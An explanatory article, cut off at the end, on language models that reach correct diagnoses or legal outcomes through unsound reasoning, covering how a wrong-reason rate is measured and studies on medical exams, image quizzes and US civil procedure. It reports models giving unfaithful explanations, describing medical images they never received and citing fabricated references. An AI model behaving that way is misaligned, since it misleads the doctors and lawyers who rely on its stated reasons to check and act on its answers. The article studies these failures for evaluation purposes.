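# Correct conclusions reached through flawed clinical or legal reasoning by language models

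## What counts as a right conclusion with wrong reasoning

Doctors, lawyers, patients and litigants put questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An answer usually includes a conclusion (a diagnosis, treatment or legal outcome) and written reasoning for it. The conclusion can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. For example, a model can name the right disease after ruling out another on a false ground, or give the right outcome of a lawsuit by applying a rule that no court uses. Both answers would pass a test that compares only the conclusion with an answer key.

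Suppose a 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, tearing chest pain that runs through to his back. His blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. A model answers "aortic dissection", a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, and a scan confirms it. One of the model's stated reasons is that the man cannot be having a heart attack because his first electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) was normal. This reason is wrong because a first ECG can look normal during a heart attack, so emergency doctors repeat it and test the blood for signs of damaged heart muscle.

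The legal example adapts one used to explain legal analysis in *MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions on data-protection law. A US federal court enters a civil judgment on a Friday. The losing party has 30 days to file a notice of appeal, the thirtieth day is a Sunday, and she files on the Monday. Her lawyer asks a model whether the notice is in time. The model correctly answers yes but gives the wrong reason, that weekend days do not count towards the 30. The federal rules count every day, and they move the deadline to the next working day only when the last day falls on a weekend or holiday.

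### The form that reasons take in the two professions

The false statement in the clinical example belongs to the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings, with reasons for ranking or excluding each. For sudden chest pain, the list would include a heart attack, an aortic dissection, a clot in the lungs and some harmless conditions. Most of the tests a doctor orders help to rank these diseases. When a model excludes one for a bad reason, the top of the list may not change, and someone who reads only the top won't notice the error.

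Law students learn to organize an analysis as Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion (IRAC). In the example, the issue is whether a Monday filing is timely, the rule is the method of counting days, the application fits that method to the calendar, and the conclusion is "yes". The model got the rule wrong. Lawyers support a rule by citing authority, which can be a statute, regulation, precedent or other source. Some authority binds a court and some only persuades it, and the distinction varies by country. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that precedent binds courts in common-law systems, though more strictly in some than in others, while continental systems have no formal rule of binding precedent but still give great weight to a consistent line of decisions. A model can therefore cite a real case and describe it accurately, but wrongly treat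 it as binding.

IRAC is a way of laying out an analysis, and Linna and Linna say that it does not describe how judges reason. It also has no letter for the facts. A model that misread the date of the judgment would go wrong before it reached any rule.

Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer and that developers may hide from users. An answer can come with two sets of reasons, a long one in the trace and a short one in the reply, and a false statement may appear in only one of them. Anyone reporting how often models reason badly has to specify which text the grader read.

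### The two-by-two table and the wrong-reason rate

From here on, "sound" reasoning means reasoning whose factual and legal premises are true and whose steps support the conclusion. Logicians use the word more strictly, so that a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. In medicine and law, good reasoning seldom guarantees a true conclusion. If 95 of 100 patients with the same findings have a particular disease, a doctor who diagnoses it in all 100 reasons well each time but is wrong about five of them. Sound and unsound reasoning can therefore each lead to either a right or a wrong conclusion.

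Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a grader finds unsound reasoning behind 30% of the right answers.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 56 answers | 24 answers |
| Wrong conclusion | Honest misses, such as a rare disease that looks exactly like a common one | Errors that follow from a false premise or a bad step |

The bottom row holds the other 20 answers, and the figures above do not determine how they divide. The wrong-reason rate comes from the top row alone. It is the share of correct answers whose written reasoning a grader judged unsound:

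wrong-reason rate = 24 / (56 + 24) = 30%

The share of all answers that are both right and soundly reasoned is the accuracy multiplied by one minus the wrong-reason rate. A model that scores 80% on an ordinary test and has a wrong-reason rate of 30% is therefore right for good reasons in only 56% of its answers (0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56).

The wrong-reason rate depends on the denominator. The same 24 answers are 30% of the correct answers but 24% of all answers, and these percentages measure different things. Accuracy alone also doesn't show which of two models gives more correct answers with sound reasoning. A second model with 70% accuracy and flawed reasoning in 10% of its correct answers would give 63 correct and soundly reasoned answers per 100, seven more than the first, but would rank lower on any test that scored only conclusions.

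The rate also depends on the grader. If the grader in the example had overlooked eight of the 24 flawed answers, the rate would have been 20%. Graders may be doctors, lawyers, or model judges, which are language models that researchers use to grade another model's answers. They often work from a rubric. Each rubric item is a criterion with a point value, which the grader marks as met or not met. Anyone can mark "Diagnoses aortic dissection" from the conclusion, but marking "Does not treat a normal first ECG as excluding a heart attack" requires reading the reasons. A flawed answer can therefore get nearly full marks on a rubric made up mostly of items like the first.

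### Unsound, incomplete and unfaithful reasoning

People who call a model's reasoning "wrong" may mean any of three faults. The dissection case can illustrate each one.

The ECG claim is a false premise, so it makes the reasoning unsound. Suppose the model had left it out and written only that tearing pain and unequal blood pressures suggest a dissection. Both statements are true and support the diagnosis, but the reasoning is incomplete because it never mentions a heart attack, which every emergency doctor would want to see considered. Whether such a gap also makes the reasoning unsound is partly a matter of judgment. It does if the conclusion depends on the missing step, as when a lawyer argues that a contract is enforceable but skips the one requirement in dispute. Otherwise, the gap is more a lack of thoroughness. Graders who judge such gaps differently will report different wrong-reason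 rates for the same answers.

Reasoning is unfaithful when it doesn't reflect what determined the answer. Suppose the model's account of the dissection is medically perfect, but the model settled on the diagnosis because the user's question ended with "my colleague thinks it's a dissection". A panel of cardiologists would find nothing wrong with the account. Bad reasoning can also be faithful. If the model really did rule out the heart attack because of the ECG, its false statement faithfully reports how it reached the diagnosis.

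Someone who knows the field can find a false premise by reading the answer, and an omission by comparing the answer with a list of what it should contain. To establish faithfulness, researchers have to experiment on the model, for instance by removing the colleague's opinion and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. The wrong-reason rate measures only soundness.

### How the professions handle the problem among people

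Courts long ago had to decide how to treat a right result that rests on a wrong reason. Under American law, the treatment depends on who gave the reason.

In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a reviewing court must affirm a correct decision even if the court below "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". Gowran, a shareholder, had received a dividend in preferred stock and sold the stock back to the company within months. The tax commissioner demanded more tax on the theory that the company had redeemed a stock dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals rejected that theory but upheld the demand on the ground that the dividend itself was taxable. This was also wrong, since Congress had explicitly exempted stock dividends. The Supreme Court still sided with the government, because the shares had cost Gowran nothing and everything he got for them was therefore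 taxable income. As a safeguard, the Court let him apply for a chance to prove further facts that might matter under this new theory.

A little over five years later, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this to a government agency. The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while their plans to reorganise it were before the Commission. The Commission found no fraud, but it ruled that the managers must give up those shares at cost plus 4% interest, on the ground that principles already laid down by courts forbade such purchases. The Court found that the precedents did not forbid them. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better reason, that the agency's long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission might have had the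 power to act on that reason. But the Commission had not done so, and its order could be upheld only on the grounds it had given.

The Court explained the difference by saying that when an appellate court can work out the correct legal ground itself, sending the case back for the same result would waste time. The appellate court cannot supply the ground when the decision depends on a judgment that belongs to someone else, whether a jury's finding of fact or a policy choice that Congress left to an agency. Congress itself is treated more generously. Stack (2007) observes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds other than those Congress stated.

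Justice Black, who dissented in *Chenery* with two colleagues, thought sending the case back was pointless. He wrote that the Court was conceding that the Commission could do exactly what it had done, and was returning the case so that the Commission could use more words. His view gained some support when the Commission rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947 in an opinion by Justice Murphy, one of the 1943 dissenters. The rule also has exceptions. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes, the Court rejected a lower court's view that almost any agency error requires a fresh decision. According to the National Law Review, the Court recognised that a case need not go back when the error had no bearing on the procedure or the substance of the decision, but declined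 to say exactly when that is so.

The distinction also applies fairly well to language models. A cardiologist who has the scan can reject the model's remark about the ECG and still accept the diagnosis, much as the Court upheld Gowran's tax bill. A patient at home, or a lawyer working outside her field, cannot replace the wrong reason with the right one. They rely on the model's judgment and have only its stated reasons to assess it by.

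Outside the courtroom, people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

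Twenty is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* when they repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Average ratings after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error.

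A grader who knows that the diagnosis is correct while marking a model's reasoning is in a similar position, and may well judge the ECG remark leniently. This is an inference, because the experiments varied the chance outcome of an operation, not the correctness of a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis is also better evidence of good thinking than a patient's survival. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, but a grader who has the patient's record and the model's reasons has much less need of such indirect evidence.

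### Whether reasons matter if the answer is right

Justice Black's impatience reflects a more general view that a reliably right answer needs no good reasons, and that grading the reasons is a matter of taste. On this view, a patient with a dissection needs someone to find it, and should prefer a program that is right 95 times in 100 but explains itself badly to a doctor who is right 85 times and explains himself well. Doctors have never insisted on understanding a treatment before using it. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts.

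Much of this is correct, and it may be entirely correct where a model only flags scans for a specialist to read. The weak point is the word "reliably". A model that applied the false rule about weekends would correctly answer a hundred questions in which the thirtieth day is a Sunday and the party files on the Monday. If the party files on the Tuesday, the notice is late, but a lawyer who skips weekends in her count believes she has until day 42, eleven days after the true deadline. A late notice ordinarily means that her client loses the right to appeal. A score on conclusions shows only that a model was right on the cases in the test. The model's reasons can help show where it will stop being right, at least if they actually drove the answer.

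People also use reasons to decide what to do next. A dissection can block one of the arteries that feed the heart, so the man in the emergency department may also be having a heart attack. A doctor who accepted the model's remark about the ECG might not order the repeat ECG or the blood test that would reveal it. In law, the reasons often affect later cases, because courts that follow a precedent look at the ground of the decision as well as who won.

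Reasoning also matters for checking a conclusion, because nobody has the correct answer at the moment of use, and the only way to test the conclusion short of redoing the work is to examine what supports it. For Linna and Linna, legitimate judging requires every step to be open to scrutiny by the parties, through the appeal courts, and by the public. The Court took a similar position in *Chenery*, holding that judges cannot review an action unless they know the considerations behind it. Unfaithful reasoning puts this kind of checking at risk, since a reader who checks reasons that played no part in producing the answer learns only that the answer can be defended. A false reason can do harm whether or not it produced the answer, because the doctor or lawyer who reads it may act on it.

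## Right diagnoses reached through faulty clinical reasoning

As the dissection example showed, a differential diagnosis can include a false reason and still list the right disease first. Models reach such answers in several ways, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens.

### How a faulty differential can end at the right diagnosis

A single finding is sometimes enough to identify the correct diagnosis. A question in Spain's national examination for doctors seeking specialist training describes an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become swollen and rounded (digital clubbing). Lung cancer is the most plausible cause, and new clubbing in a smoker points to it so strongly that a candidate can choose it without considering anything else. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) also asked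 language models why they rejected each distractor, or wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

MedGemma-27B, a medical model, chose cancer. It rejected pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, because it "is not usually associated with digital clubbing", but fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. A physician's commentary on the question correctly explains that the other diseases can cause clubbing, but not so suddenly. The model's mistake did not affect the answer here because the sudden onset already favoured cancer. In a patient whose fingers had changed over several years, the same mistake would rule out one of the likelier explanations.

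The list of options also helps the model, since it narrows the answer to four or five diseases. Even the wording of the options can help. For *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built five-option questions from radiology teaching cases and took the distractors from the alternatives that experts had listed for each case. The correct option was the longest in over half of the draft questions, compared with the fifth expected by chance. They think this is because the true diagnosis tends to have a more specific description. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on those questions, which suggests that they relied partly on length. The team removed questions to reduce the bias.

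A model may be able to answer a question about an X-ray or a photograph from the text alone. Yao and colleagues gave their questions to four text-only models and discarded 1,074 that all four answered correctly. If the models had guessed independently among five options, all four would have been right on only about one question in 600. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which covers ten domains, 46% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. This figure is generous because each question had five chances of a lucky guess. The image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

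*MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models readily describe medical images they were never given, including signs of disease, and still score highly. Their scores fell markedly when the models were instructed to guess without an image. A model that describes a missing image can name the right disease even though every visual reason it gives is made up.

A model may also misread a real image in the direction the rest of the case suggests. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, tested this with three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. They paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two artificial photographs of the same person. One photograph showed a sign of the disease the X-ray suggested, and the other showed a lookalike, such as acne in place of chickenpox blisters. When the models saw only the lookalike photographs, they wrongly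 reported a significant abnormality in 25% to 37.5% of cases, depending on the model. When they also saw the X-rays, they did so in 45% to 57.5% of cases.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when it was given only a photograph. When the same photograph came with an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it described the nails as discoloured, thickened and too curved. Those features would fit yellow nail syndrome, a rare disease that affects the nails and lungs.

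These percentages don't measure how often models reached the right diagnosis for the wrong reason, because Banerjee and colleagues did not score the diagnoses. They also chose the photographs to mislead and used a model as the judge. Gemini was the only model whose increase could have been due to chance. Still, the experiment shows how a model can give a false reason for a right diagnosis. An X-ray may well point to the true disease, and a model that follows it will then be right even if it also reports a supporting skin sign that isn't there.

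### GPT-4V on an image quiz

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early count of right answers with wrong reasons. It tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, in October 2023 and March 2024. The model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the method is still instructive.

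The team used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They told GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each working within one specialty, first answered the questions and then graded the three parts of the model's response. GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians without reference materials, a difference that could be due to chance. With reference materials, the physicians reached 95.2%.

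The physicians found a flaw in 35.5% of the model's correct answers, or about 60 of 169. Image descriptions were flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, step-by-step reasoning in 12.4%, and medical knowledge in 8.9%, with some answers flawed in more than one part. In one case, the model diagnosed a severe form of syphilis but did not identify two pictures of skin lesions, taken at different angles, as showing the same disease. In another, it chose the right explanation for a pupil that responds to near objects but not properly to light. However, it gave no sound reason for excluding the Argyll Robertson pupil, which behaves the same way but has a very different cause.

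Some of these flaws may be too small to make the reasoning unsound, since the grading guidelines included a "partially correct" mark for responses that missed minor details. A single physician graded each question. When additional physicians regraded 34 of them, agreement was lowest for the image descriptions, which contributed most to the headline figure. Agreement on these was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.70 for the step-by-step reasoning.

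The rate could also be too low. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Weaker graders may have missed errors, although the correlation could have other causes because the questions differed between specialties. The physicians could also see the official answer, which may have made them lenient, as Baron and Hershey's students were towards decisions that turned out well.

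The same model did better in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (2025). Three raters (a doctor, a nurse and a medical student) compared its explanations with those of experts, without knowing which was which or whether the model had answered correctly. For the 95 correct answers, they preferred the expert's explanation 19 times and the model's 15 times, and had no preference in the other 61. But a reader can like an explanation that contains a false statement, and the raters looked for specific errors only in the 55 wrong answers. They found that the model had misunderstood the image in 42 of those.

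Reviewers often focus on the answers a model got wrong. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, for example, DeepSeek R1 answered 93 of 100 exam questions correctly, and a clinician analysed its reasoning in the other seven. This is a good way to learn why a model fails, but it cannot produce a wrong-reason rate, which is the share of the 93 correct answers that were reached through faulty reasoning.

### The Spanish residency examination

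The clubbing question comes from a study by Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, the most detailed count of wrong reasons in recent models. They tested four open models, which a hospital can run on its own hardware, on the *Médico Interno Residente* (MIR) examination. Spanish doctors take this examination, and their rank determines which specialty and hospital they can choose. The models had 8 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers estimate that the three larger ones would have ranked between about 1,600th and 3,000th in 2023, with at least 41 of the 45 specialties still open to them.

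To study the reasons, the team started with 123 questions for which a physician had published comments on at least two of the options. The test set was the 108 questions on which the physician agreed with the official answer. For each option, a model had to say whether to mark it and give a one-sentence clinical reason. Llama-3.3-70B then judged each reason against the physician's comment, labelling it "same" if the two matched, "valid" if the reason was different but correct and sufficient, and "wrong" otherwise. An answer counted towards the wrong-reason rate if the model chose the correct option but rejected at least one distractor for a reason labelled "wrong".

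| Model | Correct answers with graded reasons | Of these, with a wrongly rejected distractor | Wrong-reason rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 23 | 38% (27–51%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 15 | 19% (12–29%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 11 | 15% (9–25%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 9 | 13% (7–24%) |

The counts in the third column are calculated from the published percentages. The smallest model was reliably worse than the two largest, but the other differences could be due to chance. MedGemma is Gemma with extra medical training, which made no detectable difference to the wrong-reason rate.

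The models were about as confident in correct answers with a wrong reason as in their other correct answers. The team measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option. On average, this was between 0.4 points lower and 2 points higher for the answers with a wrong reason. That is understandable, since a model can be rightly confident about lung cancer and mistaken about fibrosis. But a hospital could not catch these answers by sending only the low-confidence ones to a doctor.

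#### Rates per question and rates per reason

The judge labelled 11% to 21% of the individual distractor reasons "wrong", depending on the model. The rates per question are mostly higher because each question gives the model several chances to make a mistake. If a question has three distractors and each reason has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one wrong reason = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

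The same formula would turn 11% and 21% into 30% and 51%, well above the observed 13% to 38%. Mistakes probably cluster, with several occurring on the same difficult question. The physicians also did not comment on every option, so some questions had fewer than three graded reasons, and the rates per reason appear to include reasons from wrong answers. A study that grades more reasons per answer will still tend to report a higher wrong-reason rate for the same model, so the MIR figures are not directly comparable with the 35.5% from Jin and colleagues, whose physicians graded three broad parts of each answer.

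#### How far to trust the MIR figures

No physician checked the judge's labels, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues show one that is mistaken. A question about advanced diabetic kidney disease included the false option that heavy protein loss in the urine is unlikely. Gemma rejected it because heavy protein loss is likely, which was also the physician's reason. The judge labelled this "wrong", and did the same for two other models. Such errors inflate the rate, and the counts are so small that removing one answer from Gemma's nine would lower its rate from 13% to 12%.

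The judge may also have missed real errors. Between 64% and 74% of the reasons were "valid", meaning they differed from the physician's. The physician's comment could not confirm these, so the judge had to rely on its own medical knowledge. The "wrong" label covers irrelevant or overly vague reasons as well as false ones, so some of the answers counted here may have incomplete reasoning but no false premise.

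The results come from small models released in 2025. The team switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, so the study did not test reasoning models. Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Gemma's accuracy on the 108 questions fell from 77% when it gave only an option number to 62% when it had to justify each option. The study did not test whether the stated reasons reflected how the models reached their answers.

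#### The images that made no difference

About one MIR question in eight comes with a clinical image. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave 171 of these to the two models that accept images, first with the correct image, then with none, and then with the image from a different question. Gemma's accuracy was 67.8%, 69.6% and 67.3% respectively. MedGemma's was 62.6%, 64.9% and 63.2%. Each model answered more than half of the questions correctly under all three conditions (58% for Gemma and 56% for MedGemma).

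The images changed 13% to 20% of the answers, but about as many changed for the worse as for the better. This may be due as much to the examination as to the models. After Yao and colleagues removed the questions that text-only models could answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of images supplied. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with images in an earlier radiology study, which is one reason *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* used it as a baseline for newer models.

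### A high correlation between diagnosis and reasoning

Evidence from a large hospital study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) ran ten models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the records of 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each patient and wrote their reasoning. Three model judges then scored the models' diagnoses and reasoning from 1 to 5.

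Across 3,033 case-model pairs, the diagnosis and reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. (This count is puzzling, since ten models and 300 cases allow at most 3,000 pairs.) The two scores never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues infer that diagnosis and reasoning are tightly connected, which they say "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

The absence of large gaps means that no diagnosis scoring 5 came with reasoning scoring 2 or less, so the jury found no fully correct diagnosis with very poor reasoning. But a false reason for excluding one disease might lower the reasoning score by only one point, and the correlation does not show how often this happened.

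The correlation covers both right and wrong diagnoses, whereas the wrong-reason rate covers only the right ones. Suppose two models each diagnose 100 patients and get 50 right, and a grader marks the reasoning behind each diagnosis as sound or unsound.

| | Right, sound | Right, unsound | Wrong, sound | Wrong, unsound | Rank correlation | Wrong-reason rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 42 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 0.85 | 16% |
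| Model B | 50 | 0 | 8 | 42 | 0.85 | 0% |

Both models show the correlation that Bassett and colleagues observed, but Model A gives unsound reasons for 16% of its correct diagnoses, while Model B does so for none. Most of the correlation comes from wrong diagnoses with unsound reasoning.

A rank correlation also does not measure how strict the grader is. The jury's scores averaged about one point lower than the specialists'. Adding a point to every reasoning score would not change the correlation, because the order would stay the same, but it could greatly change how many correct diagnoses have reasoning that meets a given standard.

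The way the jury scored reasoning probably strengthened the correlation. The reasoning score reflects how closely a model's account matches the specialists', so a model that argues for the wrong disease will usually lose points on both scales. The jury did not have the patients' records, so it could not have checked whether a blood result a model quoted was real. According to one description in the paper, the jury did not have the specialists' reasoning either, which is hard to reconcile with the score's definition.

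Pattern matching would not necessarily produce a low correlation either. A program could recognise hepatitis B from a set of blood tests, then recite the textbook grounds for the diagnosis and score well on both scales. Bassett and colleagues acknowledge that fully answering whether models reason like physicians is beyond the scope of their study.

Human graders can also be generous. In one printed example, a model correctly diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery. It wrote that the CT images of the head, "particularly with contrast", would help rule out a bleed. It never said what the images showed, and doctors normally look for a fresh bleed on a scan without contrast. The specialists, who had noted in their own reasoning that the scan showed no bleed, gave the model 5 out of 5.

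### Evidence on newer and larger models

The most direct evidence on frontier models would be physicians' grades for the reasoning behind their correct diagnoses. *MedGuideX* (2026) comes close. It describes a small model trained on clinical guidelines and compares its explanations with GPT-5's on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Two practising physicians each reviewed 20 of the cases, seeing the two explanations in random order without the models' names. They compared the explanations for faithfulness to the evidence, validity, completeness and clarity, and the paper reports an advantage for the small model.

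Using only cases that both models got right is a good design, because a wrong diagnosis cannot influence the comparison. But the physicians only chose the better of two explanations, so their choices don't establish whether either one was sound. The specialists in Johannesburg also scored one model response for each of their 300 patients. Those scores were used to calibrate the jury, and Bassett and colleagues do not report them separately for correct diagnoses.

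*Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports a more favourable result for GPT-5 on a postgraduate orthopaedics examination. The model's reasoning for its correct answers was usually of high quality, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, in correct and incorrect answers alike. The share of correct answers judged to rest on faulty reasoning would therefore depend heavily on whether the grader counted a false reference as a false premise.

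Other work suggests that strong models are weakest at differential diagnosis. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 frontier models had to diagnose 20 complicated cases of blood cancer, requesting further information one item at a time. Every model scored lowest on differential reasoning, on average 23 percentage points below diagnostic accuracy. In the inpatient study, all ten models also scored lower for the differential than for the diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, averaged 2.64 for the differential and 3.29 for the diagnosis.

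*VeriDx* (2026) found that models given clinical information in stages often added too many diseases to the differential and failed to shorten it as new evidence arrived. Many still reached an acceptable final diagnosis. An overlong list is a different fault from a false reason, and the 23-point gap probably reflects omissions and poor ranking as well as false statements. The gap is also a difference between average scores over right and wrong diagnoses, so it does not mean that models gave wrong reasons 23% of the time.

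### How physicians respond to support for an answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians examine the support for a model's answer before deciding whether to accept it. They asked 46 physicians to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that looks up medical texts and cites the passages it used. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

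The benefit depended on whether the citations seemed to support CORA's answer. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the correct answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if at least one citation appeared to support it, compared with 17 of 50 (34%) if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did.

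Physicians had reason to give weight to the citations. Among the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 66% of the time when they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians could not reliably tell such passages from ones that did establish it.

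The study does not prove that the citations caused these choices. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer persuasive may have been more willing to see support for it in the passages. The figures on resisting wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the quality of the citations separately from the correctness of the answer.

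If the effect is real, poor support is a problem even when the model is right. The physician did not adopt CORA's answer in 33 of the 50 cases where it was correct but none of CORA's citations seemed to support it.

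## Right legal outcomes resting on misapplied rules or unsupported citations

The physicians who used CORA treated its citations as evidence for its answers. Citations matter even more in law, because a court expects a party to support each disputed rule with authority. A model that reaches the right outcome can still misapply a rule or cite authority that does not support its claims.

### How a misapplied rule can still give the right outcome

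A claim for negligence usually succeeds only if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her harm. Suppose a woman slips in a supermarket on a spill that the staff had ignored for an hour, but isn't hurt. Her claim fails because she suffered no harm. A model also concludes that the claim fails, but its reason is that a supermarket owes no duty to someone who hasn't bought anything yet. This is wrong, since shops also owe a duty to people who are browsing. If she had broken her wrist, all three elements would be present and she should win, but the model's mistake about duty would still lead it to reject her claim.

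Each element can be present or absent, which makes eight possible sets of findings, and seven of them lead to dismissal. When the woman is unhurt, six of the seven wrong sets of findings still lead to the correct dismissal. When she has a broken wrist, all seven wrong sets lead to the wrong outcome. A test made up mostly of failing claims will therefore hide more mistakes than one made up mostly of successful claims. Graders who mark each element separately, as in some methods based on IRAC, would catch the mistake in either version.

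A model can also reach the right outcome on a mistaken ground when any one of several grounds is enough. A judge can set aside a contract for fraud or for duress, so a model that wrongly finds duress will still be right that the contract can be set aside if there was fraud.

Many legal questions also have only two possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right outcome on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and does no better than chance on the other 40. It will get about 20 of those 40 right by luck, so its accuracy will be about 80% and its wrong-reason rate about 25% (20/80). If each question had four options, it would get only about 10 of the 40 right, and its wrong-reason rate would fall to about 14% (10/70).

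Two errors in a calculation can cancel out. If a US federal court enters a judgment on 10 March, a 30-day period for appeal ends on 9 April. A model that counts 10 March as day one will end the period a day early, but if it also treats March as having 30 days, it will still arrive at 9 April. For a judgment entered on 14 April, only the first error has any effect, and the model gives 13 May instead of 14 May.

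### Flawed premises on a civil procedure test

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, counted how many correct answers language models gave with flawed reasoning on 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure. Each question came with the relevant rules and exceptions, so the models had to apply the law but not recall it.

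The team divided each answer into premises and a conclusion, then checked the premises for three faults. Misinterpretation means misreading or misapplying a rule, misreading the situation, or leaving out part of what the question supplied. An irrelevant premise does not help answer the question and may divert the argument. A factual hallucination contradicts the facts of the question or adds invented ones. If the model chose the correct option despite any of these faults, the team classified the answer as a "Right Conclusion from False Premise(s)".

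GPT-4o graded the answers. The wrong-reason rates below are calculated from the two published columns.

| Model | Right conclusion | Right conclusion and no flaw found | Wrong-reason rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 13.1% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.1% | 13.7% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.7% | 21.7% | 48% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.5% | 41.7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 44.5% | 40% |

All five models are several generations old. The stronger ones gave flawed reasons for a smaller share of their right answers, but right answers with flawed reasons were no rarer as a share of all answers. They made up 24% of Mistral's answers and 29% of GPT-4o's, while wrong answers made up 63% of Mistral's and 26% of GPT-4o's. When a model drew a conclusion from false premises, whether or not the conclusion was right, at least one of those premises was a misinterpretation about 96% of the time.

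The wrong-reason rates are probably too high. Four students, using the textbook's explanations as a guide, also graded 30 answers from each model except GPT-4o. They found flaws in about 15 of the 49 right answers, or 31% (another count in the same paper gives 13 of 48). On the full test, GPT-4o found flaws in 54% of the right answers from those four models. The 30 questions may have been easier than the rest, but GPT-4o was also a stricter grader. It found flaws in 8 of the 36 answers the students had considered flawless.

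One published example shows how strict GPT-4o could be as a grader. A woman called Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and hasn't decided what to do afterwards. In law, she is domiciled in Colorado, because she lives there and has no definite plan to leave. A model reached this conclusion but described her intentions as "somewhat ambiguous". GPT-4o marked the remark as a misinterpretation, on the ground that open-ended plans count as an intention to stay indefinitely. But the remark is hardly a false premise, since Mishra and colleagues themselves call her plans ambiguous when they explain the question.

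### Newer models on Chinese law

In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report even higher rates for more recent models. They tested agents on questions of Chinese law. Agents are models that plan their work and use tools, such as a search engine for statutes. The 18 systems included agents built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the same companies have since released more capable models.

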